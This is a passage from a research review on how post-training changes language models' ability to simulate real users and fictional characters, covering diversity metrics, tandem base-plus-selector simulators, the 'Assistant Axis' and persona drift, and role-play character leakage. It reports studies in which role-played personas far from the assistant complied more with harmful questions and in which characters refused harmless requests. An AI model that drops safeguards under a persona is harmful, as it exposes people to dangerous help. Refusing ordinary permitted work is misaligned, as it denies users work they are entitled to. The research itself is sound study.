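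A score of 0.97 doesn't mean that base models sound like people, because embeddings mostly capture what a turn is about. Kang and colleagues warn against using embeddings to tell real people from simulated ones, since they tend to ignore the emotional and cultural side of an utterance, and the same warning applies to their MAUVE scores. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that every simulator looked close to real users when they compared conversations as raw text, which they attributed to shared words and topics. The gaps appeared when they compared descriptions of how the users behaved. Shared topics would raise the scores of base and tuned models alike, so the differences in the table probably still mean something, but the high absolute scores are less trustworthy.

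### Eight versions of the same turn

MAUVE uses only one reply per conversation at a time, so a model could score well by saying suitable things across a thousand conversations, even if its replies to any one of them were almost identical. Generating eight replies per context makes it possible to check for this.

The Vendi score estimates how many distinct replies a set contains. The calculation takes the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between every pair of replies, scales them to sum to one, and returns the exponential of their entropy. Eight unrelated replies score 8. If they instead form two unrelated groups of four, and the replies within each group mean the same thing, the two nonzero scaled eigenvalues are both 0.5, the entropy is ln 2, and the score is 2.

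On Reddit, base models scored between 6.2 and 6.5, and tuned models between 3.3 and 5.1. The loss is probably larger than this gap, because Kang and colleagues removed exact duplicates before scoring, so if a model gave the same reply five times, only one was counted.

On WildChat, MAUVE and the Vendi score rank the tuned models differently. The tuned Qwen3 14B had the best MAUVE of the tuned models, 0.87, but its Vendi score was only 3.3, meaning its eight replies were about as varied as 3.3 distinct ones. The tuned Mistral Small had a MAUVE of 0.62 and a Vendi score of 5.5, not far below its base version's 6.0. Researchers might reasonably choose different models depending on whether they need a varied set of speakers or the right overall mix of topics.

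The Vendi score has no human value to compare against, because each real conversation contains only one next turn. Garbled replies also raise the score, just as inventive ones do. The score shows that tuned models vary less than base models, but not whether base models vary as much as people do, or more.

### What people do with a turn

Dialogue acts describe what a turn does, such as giving information, asking for it, or saying goodbye. On MultiWOZ, Kang and colleagues used a classifier to label the acts in each generated turn. On the real turns, its labels exactly matched the existing annotations 88.6 per cent of the time. They then compared how often each act, and each sequence of acts across two or three turns, occurred with real and simulated users. They report the difference as the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from an equal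 mixture of the two. A score of 0 means a perfect match.

For single acts, the tuned version was closer to people in three of the six pairs. Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.119 after tuning and 0.175 before it (lower is closer), and Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B showed the same pattern. Perhaps this is because a person booking a table has little choice about what to do next, so a model that follows its instructions closely will usually do the same. For sequences of three turns, the advantage nearly disappeared, with Qwen2.5 14B at 0.321 tuned and 0.325 base. The tuned Qwen3 14B was well behind its base version, at 0.389 against 0.331. Two random halves of the human dialogues resembled each other more than any model resembled the humans.

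DialOp shows more clearly what the tuned models get wrong. In one conversation, the simulated traveller has ten wishes, including COVID-friendly places and outdoor seating. The other speaker says hello and asks how the traveller is. The real person said they were all right and thanked them, and the base model did much the same. The tuned model replied "I'm good! I'm in town for the day" and immediately asked for recommendations that met both of those wishes. People usually reveal such wishes as the plan takes shape, but the tuned model started working through its list in its first reply.

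The team had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, mark every place where a simulated or real traveller expressed one of the assigned wishes. Tuned simulators averaged between 2.8 and 6.6 such mentions per turn, depending on the model, compared with 0.9 for real people and between 0.9 and 1.2 for base models. These counts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because Kang and colleagues found that tuned models tended to copy the wording of the list while base models tended to paraphrase it, and copied wording is easier for Gemini to spot.

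### Tandem models

Base models sometimes write a turn that belongs in another conversation, and over a long exchange they can lose track of what the person wanted. Tuned models are better at judging whether a reply fits. Kang and colleagues combine the two in what they call a tandem model, which writes each turn in three steps:

1. The base model reads the transcript and samples several candidates for the person's next turn.
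2. A tuned model reads the dialogue and the numbered candidates, and judges which one fits.
3. The tuned model copies its choice out exactly, without changing a word.

The ban on rewriting is meant to keep the assistant's style out of the text. In one version, the tuned model first writes a plan of what the person believes, wants and intends to do next, then scores the candidates. In a simpler version, it checks each candidate against a list of criteria and takes the first that meets them all.

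Selection can filter out off-topic turns very efficiently. If a base model goes off topic one time in five and writes eight candidates, the chance that all eight are off topic is about 1 in 390,000. The MAUVE scores for two tandems, both with the tuned Qwen3 14B as selector, show how much this helps in practice.

| Collection | Mistral Small base alone | With selector | Qwen3 14B base alone | With selector |
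|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| WildChat | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| DialOp | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.64 | not reported |

On the open-ended collections there was little room for improvement, and the selector made little difference. On MultiWOZ it greatly improved one base model's score but nearly halved the other's. The selector was the same both times, so the candidates matter a good deal, but it isn't clear why the results differed so much when the two base models had similar scores. The tandem built on Mistral Small also matched human dialogue acts most closely of all the systems, at 0.088 for single acts and 0.280 for sequences of three. When the tuned Qwen3 14B both wrote the candidates and chose among them, MAUVE on MultiWOZ fell to 0.10, so the selector couldn't make up for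 poor candidates.

Kang and colleagues' results do not support the diversity part of their abstract's claim that tandem models have the best overall accuracy and diversity. Adding the selector lowered Mistral Small's Vendi score from 6.2 to 5.4 on Reddit and from 5.1 to 3.9 on MultiWOZ, where the tuned Mistral Small also scores 3.9 on its own. A selector that always picks the most fitting reply will tend to reject the odd things that people do say, so the assistant's preferences can still affect the result even though it writes none of the replies. Kang and colleagues also suggest having the selector filter out harmful turns, which would be sensible for many uses but would also remove some of the characters.

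Researchers also note that both base and tuned models are poor at imitating the limits of people's knowledge. A base model trained on Wikipedia has difficulty playing someone who has never heard of a common fact or who solves a problem by the wrong method. It can reproduce typical mistakes, but it usually makes them less often than people do. The researchers are exploring a selector that estimates how likely a person of a given background is to know something, then lets the base model use that knowledge with the same probability.

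### How far the comparison can be trusted

The tuned models were given only a few sentences of instructions, with no examples and no advice about how people talk. Mehri and colleagues tell their simulators that people make typos, dislike typing and should reveal information gradually. An instruction like that might have prevented some of the recited wishes in DialOp. Kang and colleagues also report a single average over short and long transcripts, so their results can't show whether tuned models catch up when they have more evidence about the speaker. That comparison is needed to tell a sharpened prior from broken conditioning.

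A larger study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to think that wording is not the whole explanation. The researchers collected transcripts of psychology experiments from 208,021 participants, with about 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, people see a string of letters and press E if it is an English word and R if it is not. The researchers measured how much probability base and tuned versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 gave to each person's response. Tuned versions predicted the responses less well in almost every comparison, and changing the prompt format did not remove the effect. Each transcript covers a person's whole session, so the models had plenty of evidence about that person when predicting the later responses.

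The effects are small, however, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Researchers conventionally call an effect of about 0.2 small. Pressing E or R is also very different from speaking in character. The trend may matter more than the average. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models got better at predicting people.

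Another objection is that perplexity favours base models, since their training minimised that same loss. This is not unfair if the aim is to predict what people say. But the loss also penalises overconfidence heavily, so a tuned model might score badly only because it is too confident, even if it correctly predicts which response is more common. Suppose 60 per cent of participants press E and 40 per cent press R. A model that gives those probabilities has an average loss of 0.67. One that gives 95 and 5 has a loss of 1.23, although both would name E as the more likely key and be right equally often.

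Binz and colleagues tested whether tuning only made models overconfident. If it did, the models' best guesses would be right as often as before, but they were right less often. Further training is not harmful in itself. An earlier model called Centaur got better at predicting people on tasks it had not seen (an effect of 0.28) after its developers fine-tuned it on people's responses in such experiments. The usual aim of post-training, to produce correct and helpful answers, seems a likelier cause than the extra training.

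The models' training data may also have included the test dialogues. All five collections are public, and Reddit is a common source of pretraining text. A tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so both would have had the same exposure, but tuning and the chat format might make memorised text harder to retrieve, which would widen the gap between them. Base models had very low perplexities on the chatbot logs, between 3.3 and 4.3, which could be due to memorisation or to users pasting in long passages and repeating themselves. Testing on dialogues recorded after the models' training data ended would show whether memorisation affected the results.

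In the study by Kang and colleagues, each model wrote only one turn at a time, always following a real conversation. Even in the three-turn sequences, people wrote the other two turns. Simulated speakers therefore never had to stay consistent with their own earlier lines, which is supposed to be where base models are weakest.

Mehri and colleagues tested simulated users over whole conversations, giving each simulator the goal of a real WildChat user and letting it talk to an assistant. Another model described how the simulated user behaved, including tone, kinds of request and reactions to answers, and the team compared the spread of these descriptions with that for real users. Most of the 24 simulators were tuned models following a prompt. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the closest to real users, but it rarely reproduced their terse, businesslike messages and added greetings,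 thanks and enthusiasm that the real users did not show. Many simulators also behaved much like one another, especially those from the same family.

Mehri and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of one model, Qwen3.5 4B, on writing tasks. The base version was closer to real users, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.557 against 0.609 for the tuned version, and it also did better on the other two measures. Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by only 0.020, so using the base version closed about 9 per cent of the gap between the tuned version and that baseline. Some larger tuned models did better than both versions, including Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.466, but the tuned Qwen3.5 122B did worse than the small base model, at 0.579. Mehri and colleagues call the result preliminary because it rests on one pair and one task. Their description implies that the base model had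 the same prompt as the others, written as instructions to an assistant. If so, the test may understate how well the base model can match real users.

The advantage of starting from a base model may also shrink when developers train the model to write the user's turns, as in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026). In a test with two users, *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) found that after further training on one person's messages, base models were not consistently better than tuned ones at passing for that person.

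## Where the assistant sits among a model's internal characters

Tuned models write a narrower range of speakers than their base models, but they might still represent the missing speakers internally. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues looked for them in three tuned models with public weights: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each token, every layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Earlier work found that traits such as flattery or malice correspond to directions in these numbers. Lu and colleagues wanted to see how whole characters are arranged, and where the default assistant sits among them.

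### From 275 roles to a map

The team used Claude Sonnet 4 to create 275 human and nonhuman roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and hive, and to write five system prompts for each. It also wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" Each model studied answered every question under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. It also answered the questions as itself, four times with a neutral system prompt and once with none.

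An LLM judge then sorted the responses by how fully the model had taken on the role. The team grouped fully and partly played responses separately, so one role could yield two entries, such as a full robot and a robot that admits to being an AI. They dropped any group with fewer than ten responses. For each remaining entry, they averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the response tokens, which gave between 377 and 463 points per model.

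Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and a model's average was (0, 3) as a ghost, (0, 1) as a pirate, (4, 3) as a consultant and (4, 1) as a reviewer. Each point is 2 away from the centre, (2, 2), in the first number and 1 away in the second. The squared distances are 4 and 1, so the first direction accounts for 80 per cent of the variance. If the model's average as its default assistant is (4, 2), the assistant lies at the edge of the first direction and in the middle of the second.

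A model's activations have thousands of dimensions, but just 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama account for 70 per cent of the variance between roles. In all three models, the first component runs from characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan to roles such as the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant. Roles fall in similar places along it in each model, with correlations between models above 0.92.

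The models differ more in their other components. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings such as a swarm or a hive to individuals such as a teenager, while in Gemma it runs from informal roles such as a bartender to systematic ones such as a theorist.

Lu and colleagues then placed the default assistant on each of the first ten components, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the two most extreme roles. The assistant was 0.03 from one end on the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end on the other nine, so it is an extreme character only on the first.

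The map depends partly on which roles are listed. A list with more roles like bartender and teenager and fewer like leviathan might well produce a different first component, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete. However, they got a similar first component when they repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles. Traits such as conscientious and calm were at one end, and flippant and bitter were at the other.

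### The Assistant Axis

The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation in its default persona minus the average of the points for all fully played roles. In the example with two numbers, it is (4, 2) − (2, 2) = (2, 0), which points along the first component.

In the real models, the two directions were also close, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). This agreement matters because a difference of averages exists between any two groups. Here, the direction along which the roles differed most, which the team calculated without using the assistant's own responses, was roughly the direction that separates the assistant from the other roles.

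In Llama 3.1 70B, however, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest, so Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference of averages instead.

The axis measures how far a character is from the assistant, but gives little information about which character it is. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play each of the 275 roles for one turn and then asked it a harmful question. The model complied more often in roles further from the assistant, with a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52). But the demon was much more dangerous than the angel, even though both were a similar distance from the assistant.

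Later work suggests that a single axis is a simplification. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) recomputed the axis in about thirty languages. The Chinese axis had a cosine similarity of only 0.62 with the English one, the lowest of any language with plentiful training data. The paper suggests that the assistant may be partly a different character in Chinese, because Qwen3 models decline or answer falsely on politically sensitive topics in that language. This conjecture is a good reason not to assume that a map drawn from English conversations applies to other languages.

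### Testing the map on base models

To check whether the map existed before post-training, the team repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using the tuned model's responses. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the tuned model. The points for individual roles were even more similar, at above 0.99, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Averages over so much text have much in common whatever the role, and the team appears not to have subtracted the common part before comparing them.

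The match between the two maps can't show whether the range of personas has narrowed. If tuning had made all 275 characters blander, the base model would have been reading the blander versions too, and the maps would still match.

The team also steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B by adding a multiple of the axis to their activations during text generation. The axis came from the tuned versions of the same models. Anthropic's summary is less precise and describes extracting similar axes from the base models themselves.

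A base model doesn't reliably answer questions about itself, so the researchers gave it openings to complete, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength. Steering towards the assistant produced more speakers who were therapists, consultants or other helpful professionals, and fewer with a religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful more often. In Gemma they became less outgoing and less anxious, and in Llama they became less creative and curious.

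Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant derives mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on how to individuate language models, gives the same interpretation of the result.

The assistant character may also come from text written by tuned models, which pretraining corpora may already include. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives this as a reason not to attribute a malicious persona's direction strictly to pretraining, although a classifier could detect that direction in Qwen2.5 before post-training. The judge who sorted the completions about purpose had ten labels, including medicine, coaching and religion, but none for a chatbot. The team chose the labels after summarising the completions, so chatbots were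 probably rare, but the labels can't confirm this.

### Directions that survive post-training

Researchers can test whether a tuned model keeps the base model's other characters by taking directions from the base model and applying them to the tuned one. Pushing the base model towards the assistant doesn't show this. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) ran the test for four traits in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

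The researchers used OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. Base models don't follow system prompts, so the researchers wrote a description that gave a character called Alex a trait, such as intending to cause harm. They then had the model continue a passage about what Alex would do after finding a neighbour's wallet, and did the same with a harmless Alex. The difference between the average activations for the two versions gave a direction for the trait.

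These directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Directions from the base model, even from early checkpoints, still shifted the fully tuned model towards the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training changes how strongly a trait shows but does not erase it. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only impoliteness. Evil and sycophancy fell at the next stage, direct preference optimisation, and the final stage, reinforcement learning, made little further difference. Results were broadly similar for Apertus 8B, except that evil directions from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on its tuned version.

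This is the best evidence that tuning preserves at least some of the range, but it covers only four traits, and a trait is much simpler than a character. A model that can become ruder on command may still be unable to write a particular rude person. The researchers say their analysis is limited to traits.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It compared seven base models with their tuned versions, using a direction associated with making analogies. In the base versions of Gemma 2, the direction was present in the activations, but steering along it had no effect on the output. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering worked almost as well before tuning (a score of 3.05) as after (3.14). The Assistant Axis did affect the output of Gemma's base model. But the similarity between the two Gemma maps describes only the activations, so it doesn't show whether steering along the directions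 in those maps would affect the output.

Tuning made a direction in Gemma 2 more usable, so the loss of range in a tuned model's writing doesn't necessarily mean that tuning removes abilities across the board. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, the pruning study of Llama 2 13B, also suggests this, since the tuned model scored at least as high as the base model on wealth-seeking with every pruning method.

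### Which conversations move the model

Lu and colleagues also tracked how tuned models moved along the axis during conversations on four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like support, and the philosophy of AI. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the human side. For each subject, the team invented five users with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models had no system prompt.

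Coding conversations kept all three models near the assistant. Therapy and philosophy conversations moved them away, whichever model played the user. In Llama, philosophical discussion of AI produced the most drift. Llama was most stable on writing tasks, but Gemma drifted somewhat on them. Lu and colleagues think this was probably because users had asked Gemma for specific creative voices.

To find out which messages mattered, researchers embedded 15,000 user messages and tried to predict the model's position on the axis in the response that followed. The messages explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. The model's position therefore depended more on the latest message than on its previous position. Much of the "drift" may be the model reacting to each message as users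 become more emotional or philosophical over the conversation, rather than a gradual slide.

Besides emotional distress and pressure to reflect on its own nature, demands that it describe its experience and requests for a particular authorial voice also moved a model away from the assistant. One user, for instance, wanted a passage to feel rougher and more ironic, with a hint of spiritualism. Another user, who also wanted help with prose, told the model that its third option was the closest but too full of buzzwords, and asked for something more concrete. Messages like this second one kept the model near the assistant. This difference may be why Anthropic's summary lists authorial voices among the causes of drift but also states that writing tasks keep models in the assistant's region.

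When a writer asks for a rougher voice and gets it, the model moves in the same direction as it does in persona drift, but this isn't drift because the writer requested the change. Lu and colleagues' result suggests that asking for a voice changes more than surface wording. They measured only the model's position in these conversations, so the result doesn't show whether the prose was good or resembled the voice the user wanted.

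### Why drift and leakage can both happen

Models easily leave the assistant persona but also have trouble staying in other characters, partly because the two movements have different triggers. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a prompt told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Asking about the broker's background moved the model further from the assistant, while asking how a hobby trader should do research moved it back. After enough practical questions, it returned to the assistant's usual range. It then refused half the time when the user asked about getting a fake passport, although it had consistently given unethical information before.

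Most role-play contains some practical questions. A detective has to explain his reasoning and a shopkeeper has to recommend something, and both resemble tasks that post-training rewards. A character could therefore start to sound like the assistant in an ordinary conversation, without the user doing anything wrong.

A tuned model can also leave the assistant persona without becoming the character the user asked for. When Lu and colleagues steered tuned models far away from the assistant, Llama and Gemma adopted a mystical, theatrical voice whatever role they were given. Gemma, playing a judge, answered as "the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft". This voice is neither the assistant's nor a judge's, so a low position on the axis could mean either that a model is playing its part well or that it has adopted this voice.

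In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a small number of active components called features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They compared the model's features when it wrote short responses as the assistant, as one of four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and as the author of a story about a character. At the middle layer they examined, the assistant shared 44 of the features they had selected as distinctive with the role-play personas and 7 with the story characters.

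Some of the shared features produce typical assistant behaviour. One makes the model validate the user's emotions, and was active in at least 99.5 per cent of responses for the assistant and all four personas, including the dog. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-play persona keeps a core of the assistant and adds a character on top, whereas a character in a story lacks this core. If so, a model can move far from its default and still sound like an assistant, because the distance comes from the added character.

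The comparison between role-play and stories is not entirely fair. In role-play, the user, often in distress, was talking to the persona, and most people would respond with sympathy, whereas the story setting had nobody to comfort. The study also used a small model and responses of only 50 tokens, although the team confirmed its main findings on Llama 3.1 8B. The result still gives novelists a reason to try asking for a story containing the character before asking the model to play the character.

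Danilov and colleagues also found two features that distinguish a model speaking as a character from one describing the character. One of them was active in nearly every response by the janitor, the robot and the dog, but in only 45 per cent of the teacher's and 4.3 per cent of the assistant's. The teacher was the persona closest in style to the assistant, so playing it may have required less immersion.

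The same feature was sometimes active in ordinary chats, including 23 per cent of the assistant's responses to users who expressed stress and 16 per cent of those to angry users. The assistant could then become theatrical and add stage directions. Danilov and colleagues link this to the drift that Lu and colleagues measured, but of the two models they tested, Gemma entered this state at once, while Llama moved into it over several turns.

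### How much of a character the map can hold

Because the threshold is only ten responses, a role that a model plays fully in 1 per cent of its 1,200 responses counts as much as one it plays every time. The map therefore shows which characters a tuned model can reach, but not how often it reaches them, so it could miss the drop in frequency that the sharpened-prior hypothesis predicts.

Averaging also removes the variety within a role. If a base model writes a thousand different ghosts and its tuned version writes the same ghost a thousand times, averaging gives one point for each model, and the two points could be close together. Studies that compare finished text can measure this loss, and they find that tuned models' responses vary less.

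The persona components also explain only part of the variance in a model's activations. Across 18,777 responses from ordinary chats, Lu and colleagues found that the components accounted for between 19.4 and 33.6 per cent of the total, depending on the model. They suggest that the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of each response. That is a large share for so few components, and it might be higher in conversations full of role-play. But syntax and choice of subject are much of what makes a writer recognisable, so the difference between a real night porter and an assistant's impression of one could lie mostly in the variance that the components don't explain.

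The evidence so far suggests that tuned models keep the broad differences between characters, such as human and inhuman, or kind and cruel. The evidence that they keep particular voices is much weaker. Researchers could test this by having a base model write its own characters from well-chosen openings, having the tuned version write the same characters, and comparing how far apart the characters are and how much each one varies in the two models.

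## How characters slip back into the assistant's voice in role-play

Assistant-voice leakage takes several forms in role-play, and the cause may differ from one to the next.

An open break of character is the easiest slip to recognise. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had the tuned model Gemma 3 27B play Lestat de Lioncourt, a vampire from Anne Rice's novels. After interviewing him for 102 rounds, they asked what kind of drug crack is. The model answered, "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant" and declined to discuss it.

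Sometimes only the assistant's tone returns. When the 102 rounds consisted of everyday requests for recipes and travel plans, Lestat answered the same question willingly and didn't mention being an AI. But he introduced his answer with "Here's a breakdown of what it is, how it works, and its dangers", which sounds more like a health leaflet than a vampire born into the French nobility.

Agreeableness towards the user is harder to detect in a single line, because some characters are kind. It is easiest to see in characters who wouldn't be expected to show it. In the study by Danilov and colleagues, for example, a dog character kept the assistant's emotion-validating feature. Mehri and colleagues found that simulated coders expressed thanks, which they did not find among real coders.

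A character may also know things it shouldn't. In an example from *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), two mechanics discuss the hiding place of a mirror, a warehouse, within earshot of a character. They are speaking Spanish, which the character doesn't understand. Yet when a companion wants to know what the men were talking about, the character mentions both the mirror and the warehouse.

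The most direct way to show that assistant tuning causes these failures would be to have a base model play the same characters and see whether it fails less. None of the five role-play studies in this section did this. Two of them use the term "base model" for something else. *FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for GPT-4.1, the finished chatbot it compares other models with, and *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses it for Qwen3 32B before the study's own additional training. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest because it compares two stages of post-training, but both come after supervised fine-tuning. The cause therefore has to be inferred from how each failure behaves.

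### A hundred rounds in character

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested seven tuned models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models played eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the computer HAL 9000 and the office manager Michael Scott. Each character's system prompt contained a description of roughly a hundred words and an instruction never to admit to being an AI, even if asked directly.

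Each character then had two kinds of conversation, both 102 rounds long. One was an interview with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" The other used requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as requests for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. The same models also had both kinds of conversation with no character assigned, to show their default answers.

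Running a new conversation for every test question would have taken too many resources. The team instead cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from no conversation to the full length, and asked the test questions at each point. This let them ask Lestat the same question when he had just been introduced and after 102 rounds of conversation.

An LLM judge rated how well each reply matched the character's background and style, and whether it avoided out-of-character remarks. All three ratings fell as the conversations went on, and they fell further when the user had been asking for help with recipes and trips. Answers to personality questions moved away from the character's known traits and towards the traits the same model shows when it isn't playing a character. Answers about the character's own life and expertise also got worse, but the kind of conversation made no significant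 difference to how much they declined.

The team also searched for groups of words that set a character's answers apart from the default ones. For Gaston on Gemini 2.5 Flash, these included "Gaston" together with "fights", and the word "magnificent". Phrases like "As an AI" marked the default answers. After the full conversations, the search found 41 per cent fewer such groups than at the start, so the characters had become much harder to tell apart from the plain model.

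The characters were at first worse than the plain model at ordinary tasks, such as converting a number to binary, but they gradually caught up during the interviews. Their better answers were a sign that the character was fading, not that the role-play was improving. Larger models lost less of the character over a conversation, but even the largest lost a significant amount.

The characters' refusals of harmless questions don't fit the pattern of a return to the default. From the start, the characters refused such questions more often than the plain model, and in the interviews they refused more of them as time went on. At the start, Mary Sibley, a witch played by Gemma 3 27B, advised on staging a massacre for a TV show. After 102 rounds she refused, "even for a fictional TV show". Juno MacGuff, a teenager played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, wouldn't give Minnie Mouse's address, saying she doesn't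 hand out people's home addresses. The plain model, after the same interview, said that Minnie lives in places like Toontown. Perhaps a model playing a fictional person is more inclined to treat other fictional people as real, in which case the refusals would come partly from the role-play.

### Why a character fades and what replaces it

The character's description stayed in the model's context window throughout every conversation, so losing it can't explain the decline. The longest conversations ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, and every model's window held at least 131,000.

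Models do, however, get worse at many things as their context grows. In the conversations made up of tasks, even the plain model, which had no character to maintain, gave worse answers to general instructions in later rounds. Some of the characters' decline is probably part of this general weakness. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that a growing transcript dilutes the short description at the top. The case of Paul, the agent who came back whenever Fraile Navarro restored his missing description, fits this idea, since he clearly depended heavily on that description. But dilution alone doesn't explain why conversations about recipes and trips did more damage than others, even after the team controlled for length. Lu and colleagues similarly found that practical questions brought a model playing an information broker back towards the assistant.

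Lestat's character faded over the interviews, which is hard to explain under the simulator account, because a hundred replies in his voice should have fixed him more firmly. The questions may be partly responsible. The interviewer asked Lestat, a vampire, how he handles stress in the workplace and what role gratitude plays in his life. Almost anyone could give a polite answer to such questions, and a hundred of these answers might describe a much blander speaker than the prompt did.

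Length and subject can explain why a character weakens, but not why a helpful AI replaces it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues attribute this shift to the model's "strong pretrained priors". Post-training seems a likelier reason for the model to start saying it is programmed to be safe and helpful. A base model would probably also lose track of Lestat over 100,000 tokens, but it might start writing as the interviewer or another novelist's vampire. If so, long context causes much of the loss, and tuning determines which voice replaces the character.

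Open breaks from character are the failure most likely to come from assistant tuning. The prompt explicitly forbade them, so the instruction was not too vague, and neither missing knowledge nor confusion over a long text would make a vampire say he was programmed. The length of the conversation still affects when they happen. At the start, the same model, playing Lestat, had answered with relish a question about causing pain.

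### Knowing what the character cannot know

Games and simulations often give the model a record of each scene, including who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks. The model therefore sees more than the character it is playing. Zhang wrote 480 short scenes in which the record includes a fact the character can't perceive and marks it as such.

A character might name the right place by luck, so each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In one scene the glove is in the church, and in its twin the broom is in the stairwell. Zhang measures the leak as the share of replies that name the object or place from their own scene, minus the share that name the object or place from the twin, which could only be guesses. If 70 of 100 replies named their own scene's fact and 3 named the twin's, the leak would be 67 percentage points.

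Across 11 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) of up to 40 billion parameters, characters leaked the content of speech in a language they don't know (67 points) and of English speech marked as inaudible to them (72 points). Gemma 4 31B summed up a conversation its character couldn't hear as "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer". In a second set of scenes, characters leaked private messages and actions they couldn't see. When four of the models chose where to search for a hidden object, moving it from one place to the other shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points.

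The models could mostly identify the limits they were breaking. Zhang asked them separately, out of character, whether the character could understand the speech. Ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87 per cent of the foreign-language scenes, and the leak was 68 points in the scenes they got right. One reply revealed what was said while denying that the character understood it: "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying". The same reply then mentioned the parking lot.

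Weak instructions are part of the problem. Adding a plain sentence that the character doesn't speak the language cut the leak by 33 points, but six models still leaked between 39 and 69 points. The prompt's format also mattered, and its effect differed by model. Zhang wrote the scenes in two formats, one with a full character sheet and a detailed record, and the other with a short description and a minimal record. Gemma 4 31B leaked unheard speech at 51 points in the detailed format and at 4 or less in the minimal one. Changing only the minimal format's record layout to match the detailed one raised Gemma's leak from 0 to 62 points. For Qwen3.8 27B, the character sheet made the difference, raising the leak from 9 to 68 points.

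Zhang also ran six proprietary models and the large open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro on scenes where the companion asks directly what was said. The table gives the leak in percentage points. The last column gives results for the minimal format after Zhang replaced its system prompt, character sheet, record layout and question with those of the detailed format.

| Model | Foreign speech, detailed format | Unheard speech, detailed format | Unheard speech, minimal format | Unheard speech, minimal format with all four features replaced |
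|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 | 67.2 |
| 11 open-weight models, average | 82 | 87 | 64 | 97 |

All six proprietary models used the speech in about 99 per cent of replies when the character was allowed to know it, so they weren't leaving it out every time. Four of them kept to the limit on the character's knowledge in every format. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not, so a developer who tests a character in one format can't assume that the limit will hold in another.

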